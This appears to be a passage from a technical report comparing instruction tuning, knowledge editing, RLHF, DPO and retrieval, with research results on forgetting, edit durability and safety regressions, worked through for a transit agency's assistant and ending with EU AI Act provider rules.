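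### Two directions of KL divergence

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles), then tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. A larger Llama model wrote the supervised answers. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

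| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

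Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on the arithmetic puzzles, and was 42.0% after GRPO. A model that treats every request as a puzzle would also score zero, so the drop may partly reflect that behavior rather than lost ability.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama was trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but also forgot little. These results are further evidence that on-policy data is the main cause of the low forgetting.

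To explain why it helps, Chen and colleagues describe the two methods as minimising KL divergence in opposite directions. If π* is the ideal model and π the model in training, then

supervised tuning minimises KL(π* ‖ π), and reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*)

Forward KL divergence averages over the ideal model's answers, so it heavily penalises the model being trained, π, for missing any of them. Reverse KL divergence averages over π's own answers and penalises those the ideal model would avoid. On this account, supervised tuning should cause less forgetting, because it minimises the forward divergence and so pushes π to cover all of the ideal model's answers.

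In a simulation, a single bell curve started on an old task and had to move towards a new one. By the time it covered the new task, its overlap with the old task (on a scale from 0 to 1) had fallen by 0.64 under the supervised objective and by 0.70 under the other objective.

The result reversed with two curves, one for the old task and one that had to move to the new task. The supervised objective stretched the second curve and took probability from the first, so overlap with the old task fell by 0.12. The reinforcement-learning objective moved the second curve and left the first largely intact. Two curves represent a language model better than one because it has many kinds of behaviour, but they are still a very simple picture. In the simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was much further away.

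KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama diverged more from its starting point when it learned general knowledge from another model's answers than from its own (48.4 against 39.3), but its scores on other tasks fell less (28.9 points against 34.6).

Another method gets much of the benefit with less compute. At the start of each epoch, the current model writes new answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and supervised training continues on those. On two Qwen models, this matched or beat ordinary supervised tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Using only answers that the original model wrote before training did not prevent forgetting. The agency could have the current model write new routes each epoch, since its journey planner can check them.

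### The distillation study and the learning rate

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, September 2026) reached a different conclusion. It used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The experiments independently varied the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence, and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The main students had 1 billion parameters and learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

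At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. Students trained with the supervised direction of KL learned the new tasks about equally well at both rates. In a wider sweep on arithmetic, the teacher's text even caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own at nearly every rate.

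Students that trained on their own (on-policy) text also did better when the arithmetic puzzles used four numbers instead of three, although this lead didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. In another test, the teacher reasoned in Spanish. Most students switched to Spanish too, but those that trained on their own text with the direction of KL used in reinforcement learning largely kept to English.

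Learning rate alone can't explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues included a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ in their supervised runs, and Chen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama at 5 × 10⁻⁶, yet both found substantial forgetting. When Chen and colleagues tried a tenth of their usual rate on a supervised run, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

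The training signal is a more likely explanation. Ordinary supervised tuning gives the model one correct token at each position and lowers the probability of every alternative. A teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives are acceptable, so a student can learn to answer "bus 9" and still treat "bus 14" as acceptable. The teachers also came from the same model families as the students, so their text may have been closer to what the students would already write.

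One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train separate copies of the same model on a fixed set of correct answers and on correct answers the model has just written, using single-token labels in some runs and full teacher probabilities in others for both kinds of answer. They would include learning rates well below 1 × 10⁻⁵ and compare models that reach the same accuracy on the new task. If the difference between fixed and fresh answers disappears at low learning rates, the learning rate was the main cause. If it remains only with single-token labels, the type of training signal matters more. For now, the agency should try a lower learning rate first, since that takes almost no extra work, and generate fresh answers if the model then learns too little.

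### Whether edits survive later training

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned them on unrelated data, mostly commonsense questions. On ZsRE, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits by an average of 38% of its earlier value. Adapters reduced it by 29–30%. These averages conceal large differences between models, as the success rates for 1,000 edits show:

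| Editing method and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's edits but removed most of Llama 2's, so the agency can't rely on a survival rate measured on another model. AlphaEdit's edits were generally the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of its design, because ordinary training does little to preserve the little-used directions AlphaEdit uses for its edits.

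When an edit disappeared, the old answer did not always return. One edit had changed the model's answer for where an engraver worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. The agency should therefore check for any wrong fare after training, not just $2.50.

Edited facts are also less durable than those from pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and compared them with 100 facts from pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions, after removing text related to the facts. The model retained about 80% of the pretrained facts after every kind of fine-tuning, but generally a smaller share of the edited ones.

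In one case, a ROME edit made the model give Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with a probability of 0.992. After 1.2 epochs of training on web text, that probability had fallen to 0.049, and the most probable answer was Intel. Facts from pretraining were retained better, even though their average probability was only about 0.6, so a high probability just after an edit is a poor sign that the edit will last.

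Wen and Zhang preserved edits by training only layers well above the edited one. Freezing the edited layers also seems to have helped preserve edits in Cheng and colleagues' study of Llama 2, although they report that it did more damage than training every layer. After 100 AlphaEdit changes, they give edit success as 72% with the edited layers frozen and 98% with none frozen, but that 98% matches their GPT-2 XL result. Their main results for Llama 2 after training are between 48% and 66%. Freezing still didn't save every edit, perhaps because the layers below the edited ones kept changing and so altered the keys.

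Both studies used supervised training. *DNAlign* (2026) warns that RLHF after knowledge editing may overwrite the edited parameters, but it is not yet known how many edits survive DPO or RLHF. On-policy training and a KL penalty might preserve more edits than supervised tuning does. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, so the agency should include some fare questions among them. The reference model must be the edited version, or the penalty will pull the model's answer back towards the old fare of $2.50.

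### What editing does to behaviour

Editing a model after training risks damaging behaviour it learned in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most editing methods left general abilities largely intact for about 20 successive edits. With further MEMIT edits, abilities declined more slowly in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but did not include a test of instruction following, such as IFEval, so the agency has to check that separately.

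They also found that safety scores fell after dozens of edits, even in instruction-tuned models. One of their two safety tests uses multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and the other tests whether the model recognises toxic text. Neither measures whether a model refuses a harmful request. The scores are also hard to interpret because they improved at 100 edits with many methods. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) cites earlier research in which editing introduced hidden harms, and therefore also tests its safety method on a ROME-edited chat model.

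Many edits can also affect how a model uses retrieved text. Anand (2026), in *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5 7B Instruct preferred its remembered answer to the one in a supplied passage:

preference = log P(remembered answer) − log P(passage's answer)

A model's preferences between its memory and a passage it is given are widely spread if it relies on memory for some facts and the passage for others. After 1,000 successive edits with a LoRA adapter, this spread fell by 36% across unedited facts. The error rate on the quarter of decisions the model was most confident in rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was the same to four decimal places. A heavily edited assistant might therefore follow an expired fare notice, or ignore a current one, while its benchmark scores look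 normal.

Standard editing tests can also miss larger failures. In three of the five model-method combinations that Anand tried, 1,000 edits reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, while edit success was still 100% and locality tests showed no problem.

### Harmless tuning and safety behaviour

Further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. For example, tuning the transit assistant on timetable questions might make it more willing to reveal another rider's address. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) observed this effect after tuning safety-trained models on school mathematics. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their starting points, though they fell less for larger models.

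Most remedies change the later training, for example by mixing in some of the old safety data. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead prepare the model beforehand, because whoever tunes it next may not take precautions. Their method, FRPO, maximises the reward of the worst model Q that later training could reach within a KL divergence of ρ:

max over π of [ min over Q of the average reward of Q ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

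The worst such Q multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(−r / λ) and then rescales, which makes low-reward replies more common. It has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the sign of the reward reversed. The part of the objective that depends on the reward becomes

−λ × log(average of exp(−r / λ))

A smaller λ gives bad replies more weight. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 on 80% of its replies and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 0.8 but the second scores 0.59, because a small shift could make its bad replies much more common. As λ grows, both scores approach the average and the method becomes ordinary GRPO.

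Models trained with FRPO refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO after further tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. For Mistral 7B, FRPO and GRPO led to about the same accuracy on the school mathematics (56.2% and 55.5%), so FRPO did not simply prevent later learning.

FRPO also partly protected a model's mathematical ability during later training on code. Two versions of a Qwen mathematics model, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, each scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. After both were trained on code, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the FRPO version 64.5%, with nearly equal coding scores. The FRPO result used the best value of λ, and almost all of the advantage disappeared at λ = 10. Sabbaghi and colleagues give a formula for choosing λ from the spread of rewards, which agreed with their best settings.

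### Where preference training acts in the weights

Safety behaviour may be easy to weaken because preference training leaves the weights behind the unwanted behaviour largely intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO training against toxic text. DPO barely changed the feed-forward weights that promote toxic words. It made small changes across the network that kept the model's internal states away from those that activate these weights. Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that forgotten behaviours can return after a little retraining. The study covers one behaviour in a small, old model, so its findings may not apply to current models.

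Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to bfloat16, the number format used in training. Bfloat16 stores so few digits that the next value above 0.5 is about 0.504, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was identical but the changes were no longer limited to a small part of the network.

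Piskorz and colleagues also found that training on on-policy text did not produce especially sparse weight changes. In their distillation runs, 85–90% of weights stayed almost unchanged at the lower learning rate and 52–60% at the higher one.

Reinforcement learning disturbed internal representations less than supervised tuning did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, Shenfeld and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.94 between the old and new models' representations after reinforcement learning, and 0.56 after supervised tuning. None of this research identifies a set of layers that the agency could freeze to protect its training on fines.

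### What to retest after each change

Before each change, the agency should save a copy of the model. Afterwards, it should ask both versions the same questions, as in the test protocol for edits, and compare the answers one by one. Comparing only total scores would hide the changes if training broke ten answers and repaired ten others.

| After this change | Test again | Signs of damage |
|---|---|---|
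| Instruction tuning | Every earlier edit, in several wordings; facts the model knew; refusals; disputed fines | A fare that is neither old nor new; answers in the new format to unrelated requests; agreement with false claims |
| Knowledge editing | Instruction following; refusals; earlier edits; questions with a current or an expired page in the prompt; general knowledge | Ignored length limits; trust in the expired page; a drop in general knowledge while edits still pass |
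| DPO or RLHF | Edited fares; routes; instruction following; refusals; riders who are right about their fines | Lost edits; longer answers; contradiction of riders who are right |
| Any later fine-tuning, even on harmless data | All of the above, plus KL divergence from the saved copy on the new task | Fewer refusals of harmful requests; a larger divergence than in earlier runs that passed |

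## Choosing and combining the methods

The agency can change its assistant's weights in four ways, or leave them unchanged and use retrieval. The data amounts in this table come from published projects, so a narrow task may need much less.

| | Instruction tuning | Knowledge editing | RLHF | DPO | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Carry out requests | Change chosen facts | Give answers people prefer | Give answers people prefer | Supply facts when a question arrives |
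| **Unit of data** | Instruction and good response | Fact and its new value | Comparison of responses, then unlabelled prompts | Preferred and rejected response | Document |
| **Typical amount** | 1,000 (LIMA) to over 2 million (OLMo 3) | One fact, or up to 10,000 in a batch (MEMIT) | Comparisons on 33,000 prompts (InstructGPT) | 150,000 to 260,000 pairs (OLMo 3) | One page per topic |
| **Computing cost** | One or more passes over the data | Seconds per fact | Four to eight times DPO's, with PPO | Two responses per pair, with no text to generate | Little in advance, but longer prompts and slower answers |
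| **How long it lasts** | Until later training overwrites it | The same, but often less durable | Until later training overwrites it | Until later training overwrites it | Until someone changes the page |
| **How to undo it** | Remove the adapter or restore the saved model | Restore the saved model | Remove the adapter or restore the saved model | Remove the adapter or restore the saved model | Restore the old page |
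| **How to test it** | Unseen kinds of request | Rewordings, consequences and unrelated questions | Blind comparisons with the starting model | The same, plus separate log-probabilities for both responses | Whether the search finds the page and the model uses it |

### How two surveys classify the methods

In their February 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues matched three ways to extend what a model knows (further training, editing and retrieval) to four kinds of knowledge: facts, expertise in a field, languages and preferences. They consider further training suitable for all four, but expensive and hard to control precisely. Editing suits facts and preferences. Retrieval suits facts and expertise, and is the only approach that works with a closed model. If the agency wanted its assistant to speak a language the model barely knows, it would have to train the model further.

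In August 2026, Afdideh and colleagues described 48 techniques by six properties, including the goal, the data required, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. They describe knowledge editing as a lasting change to part of a model, made as needed and based on tens to hundreds of labelled examples. Retrieval doesn't change the model, but they still count it as persistent because someone maintains the document collection.

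The two surveys differ on what editing can do. Wang and colleagues include changing preferences, such as reducing bias, while Afdideh and colleagues list updating knowledge as the only goal of knowledge editing. Wang and colleagues leave out instruction tuning because it mainly teaches skills, while Afdideh and colleagues put it in the same family as RLHF and DPO. The surveys also use the term "knowledge editing" differently. Wang and colleagues apply it to retrieval as well, and reserve "model editing" for changes to the weights.

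A third scheme is closer to common usage. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides post-training into alignment to human preferences and fine-tuning for performance. It puts editing in a separate group with unlearning (the removal of knowledge). None of the three schemes groups instruction tuning and knowledge editing together under refinement.

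Afdideh and colleagues also measured how well their nine families separate the techniques. The average silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was close to zero. They intended the families only as a guide for finding techniques. The agency should choose a method based on the fault, the available data and the agency's access to the model, regardless of the method's family.

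### A plan for the transit assistant

Before training anything, the agency should try a version of the model that already follows instructions, with the new fare and a rule about fines in its standing instructions. The rule might be "Answer questions about fines from the account record, even if the rider disagrees." If this fixes all three faults, the agency can stop there. Otherwise, it can proceed in this order:

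1. **Instruction tuning for the airport question.** The demonstrations should include a timetable or fare page, so that the model practises reading one. If the released version already answers route questions well, the agency can skip this step.
2. **DPO for the disputed fine.** The agency samples replies from the tuned model, labels them against the account records and uses the tuned model as the reference.
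3. **Retrieval for the fare.** Staff can add the fare page at any time, but they should run the final tests after all the training, which may change how the model uses the page.

DPO comes after instruction tuning so that the preference pairs show mistakes the tuned model makes. If DPO came first, instruction tuning could make the assistant forget what it had learned about fines.

Afdideh and colleagues give a longer example of such a stack: reinforcement learning for reasoning, RLHF, an adapter for a particular task, retrieval and finally a prompt. The model's developer would usually do the first two steps. An agency that adds its own adapter should check that the adapter hasn't weakened the developer's preference training.

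Weekly fare changes would strengthen the case for retrieval. Staff could update one page in minutes, or link it to the fare database so that it updates automatically. With editing, they would have to go back to the saved model each week, apply all the current changes in one batch and repeat the tests. If the tests took a day and staff couldn't start them before the fare changed, the assistant would quote the old fare for one day each week.

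If a ticket machine can't add the fare to the prompt, the fare has to be in the model's weights. The agency should finish instruction tuning and DPO, save the model, and then edit in the fare. Each time the fare changes, it should apply the new edit to the saved copy. It should edit the break-even point for the monthly pass at the same time, since that depends on the fare.

When a user disputes a fine and the prompt doesn't include the account record, the model can't determine whether the fine is unpaid, and training can't change that. In that case, the preferred response in the DPO pairs should be "I can't see your account from here", and the rejected response should be any definite answer.

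The agency can't edit the weights if it can only reach the model through an API (a programming interface to a closed model). Afdideh and colleagues say this generally leaves two options: adding context to the prompt, or generating several outputs and choosing among them. The agency could add the fare, the account record and a few solved examples to the prompt. For disputed fines, it could also generate eight replies and have a checker choose one that matches the record. If each reply independently has a 30% chance of being truthful, the chance that at least one of the eight is truthful is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. This takes eight times as much generation, and a poor checker could still choose a false reply. If the provider offers fine-tuning as a service, the agency can also submit demonstrations or preference pairs.

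### Editing a fact with a preference loss

Some methods apply an alignment technique to a refinement task, or the reverse. An early example is KDPO, from *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*. It edits facts with the DPO loss, using the model's current answer as the rejected response.

Suppose an edit should change Lionel Messi's birthplace from "Rosario, Argentina" to "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would make "Argentina" less likely after "Rosario", which could damage the model's correct knowledge of where Rosario is. KDPO instead has the model predict each token of the rejected answer after the correct beginning of the new one. After "Milan", the model already predicts "Italy", so the preferred and rejected tokens are the same and cancel out. The quantity that training increases, relative to the reference model, is

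Σ [log P(new tokenₖ | prompt, new answer so far) − log P(rejected tokenₖ | prompt, new answer so far)]

In this example, only the city contributes to the sum. In the fare edit, the dollar sign would also cancel. The model generates a new rejected answer at regular intervals, and training stops when that answer matches the new fact.

The experiments used sequences of 100 and 500 edits. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE:

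| Measure | ROME | FT-M | KDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 9.5% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| Portability | 3.4% | 29.9% | 49.3% |
| Locality | 0.7% | 4.5% | 40.4% |

KDPO was barely better than FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, at making the model give the new facts, but it did much less damage to other answers. Its advantage in portability was less consistent, and on Qwen1.5 7B it scored 42.5% to FT-M's 46.6%. These scores come from the editing metrics standard in 2024, so success may be lower when the model answers freely.

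The training procedure doesn't determine whether a change counts as refinement or alignment. KDPO, for example, trains on preference pairs, but the pairs don't reflect anyone's preferences because the rejected response is always the model's own outdated answer.

### Editing followed by reinforcement learning

Edits often fail when the model writes its own answer, and reinforcement learning can fix many of these failures. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first edits the model and then trains it with GRPO to use the new fact.

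The training text for the edit is the original model's reasoning about the question, with its final answer replaced by the new one. Selected feed-forward layers are trained on this text. A clipping rule like PPO's limits how far each edit can move the model.

In the GRPO stage, the edited model writes several complete answers to each question. The reward combines four scores, which measure whether the answer is correct, is in the right format, and contains unnecessary text, and whether the reasoning agrees with the conclusion. The edited model also serves as the reference model.

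Li and colleagues tested the GRPO stage separately by adding it to other editing methods. The table shows reliability for Llama 3 8B on 1,000 ZsRE facts. The model wrote its own answers, and a judge model marked them.

| Starting point | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Edited with FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% |

GRPO achieves little without an edit because the unedited model almost never produces an answer worth rewarding. After an edit, the new answer appears often enough for training to reinforce it. The GRPO stage used the same facts as the test, so some of the gain comes from practice on those questions. But FT-M's score on reworded questions also rose, from 15.5% to 52.7%.

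The full EtCon method reached 69.4% reliability on ZsRE with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 15.9% for AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods. Locality fell from 28.5% to 24.4%. The gain in reliability makes EtCon worth trying for the ticket machine, although it loses much of editing's speed because GRPO has to generate several answers for every edited fact.

These results suggest that changing a fact can require both an edit, which makes the new answer possible, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give it. If a fare edit fails in deployment, adding reinforcement learning may therefore help more than strengthening the edit.

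### Removing toxic directions from the weights

Editing can also replace preference training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which reduces toxic output without any gradient training. It takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and edits the middle and upper layers as follows:

1. Run both sentences through the model and subtract the internal state for the non-toxic one from the state for the toxic one.
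2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic state, which mostly represents common words.
3. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to select the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences.
4. Remove those directions from the second weight matrix of the feed-forward layer.

If P is the projection onto the selected directions, the last step is

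W′ = (I − P)W

For example, if the toxic direction is (1, 0), a layer output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Without step 2, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense.

With all its steps, ProFS reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8% using 500 pairs, while DPO reduced it to about 36% using 2,000. ProFS made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO raised it to 29.9. A method that steers the model during generation reduced toxicity further, to 13.9%, but its output was less fluent and took more computation to produce.

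ProFS is also almost unaffected by wrong labels, even when half of them are reversed. Reversing a label changes a difference t to −t, but the decomposition depends only on products such as ttᵀ, which stay the same. ProFS therefore finds what distinguishes the responses in each pair with almost no information about which one people prefer. This works well for toxicity, since removing it leaves neutral text. It could be harmful in the example of the fine, because removing the direction for agreement might also stop the assistant from agreeing with riders who are right.

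To relate ProFS to DPO, Uppaal and colleagues calculated the first DPO update for the same layers. Much of the update lay along the directions that ProFS removes, and the overlap grew when they used more pairs. They interpret ProFS as a single DPO step with the noise removed. DPO averages out the noise over many examples, whereas the decomposition in ProFS extracts the shared directions immediately.

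They also tried ProFS on a broader set of preferences, using Mistral 7B and 500 pairs. A judge model preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that editing can change preferences as well as facts. ProFS is still a limited substitute for DPO, because the result depends heavily on which directions the user removes, and a poor choice can damage useful abilities. Wang and colleagues describe another editing method that reduced toxic output but slightly harmed general performance.

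### Replacing outdated functions in code

Programming libraries regularly replace old functions, but code models keep recommending the old ones. For example, PyTorch has replaced `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()`. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editing methods on this problem in three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

They started with 145 known function replacements in eight Python libraries and collected 65,596 functions from GitHub that use the new versions. They gave each model the code leading up to the call and kept only the cases where it chose the outdated function all three times. This left more than 900 cases per model, covering over 70 outdated functions.

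AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives more trainable parameters to the most important layers, was the most successful method at producing the new function. Fine-tuning therefore outperformed ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit at a task designed for editing. AdaLoRA trained only attention layers, even though Kaplan and colleagues found that attention-only training taught a model almost no new facts. It may have succeeded anyway because the code models had already seen the new functions in pretraining and only needed to favour them.

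AdaLoRA also changed unrelated code recommendations. To reduce this, Lin and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's gradients responded to different functions. They then trained only the layers that mattered for the function they wanted to replace, excluding those that mattered for every function. Specificity, their term for locality, improved by 79.1%, 67.6% and 45.5% on the three models, while the other measures stayed about the same.

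ReplaceAPI is a simpler alternative that uses ordinary software to search the model's output for an outdated function, delete everything from that point and insert the new name. The model then continues from there. The user has to wait for the whole completion and sometimes for a second one. The new name also doesn't guarantee correct code. In the PyTorch example, the new function returns one of its matrices in transposed form, so the lines that use it may need to change too. Lin and colleagues' improved method produced correct arguments more often, but they consider ReplaceAPI suitable when only the name matters.

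The agency could similarly have software replace "$2.50" with "$3.00" in every answer. That would correct answers that only state the fare, but it would leave the old break-even point for the monthly pass and give the wrong price for any other ticket that does cost $2.50.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

A transit agency in the European Union would also need to know whether modifying a model makes the agency legally responsible as its provider under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. Even then, the duties cover only the changes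 and the new training data.

The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the test more broadly, as mainly a question of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with the one-third threshold only a rule of thumb. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

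The agency is very unlikely to reach the threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Supervised training of OLMo 3's 7B Instruct model used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. To exceed the one-third threshold, the agency would have to train that model on nearly 2 trillion tokens. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

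Critics object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that the threshold may miss techniques, such as knowledge editing, that use little compute but substantially change a model's behaviour. Changing a recommended drug dose, for example, could take seconds. The objection is strongest if regulators treat the threshold as decisive, as the FAQ's wording suggests. Under the broader test that CMS describes, a low-compute edit could still count if it significantly changed the model's capabilities, but changing a single fact probably wouldn't count, even if the error were dangerous.

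The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and include restricting a model's access to the market and fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and that it will not take full effect until 2028, so the agency should check the current rules before it releases a model.

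Separate rules apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a "substantial modification" to one can create new obligations. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the legal consequences depend on intended use, so they could differ for the same retrieval system in customer support and in medicine. They also recommend recording changes to prompts and document collections, even when the weights stay the same. The agency's entry would need to be more specific than "updated the assistant" for an auditor to see what to test, such as "Replaced the 2025 fare page with the 2026 page; weights and standing instructions unchanged."
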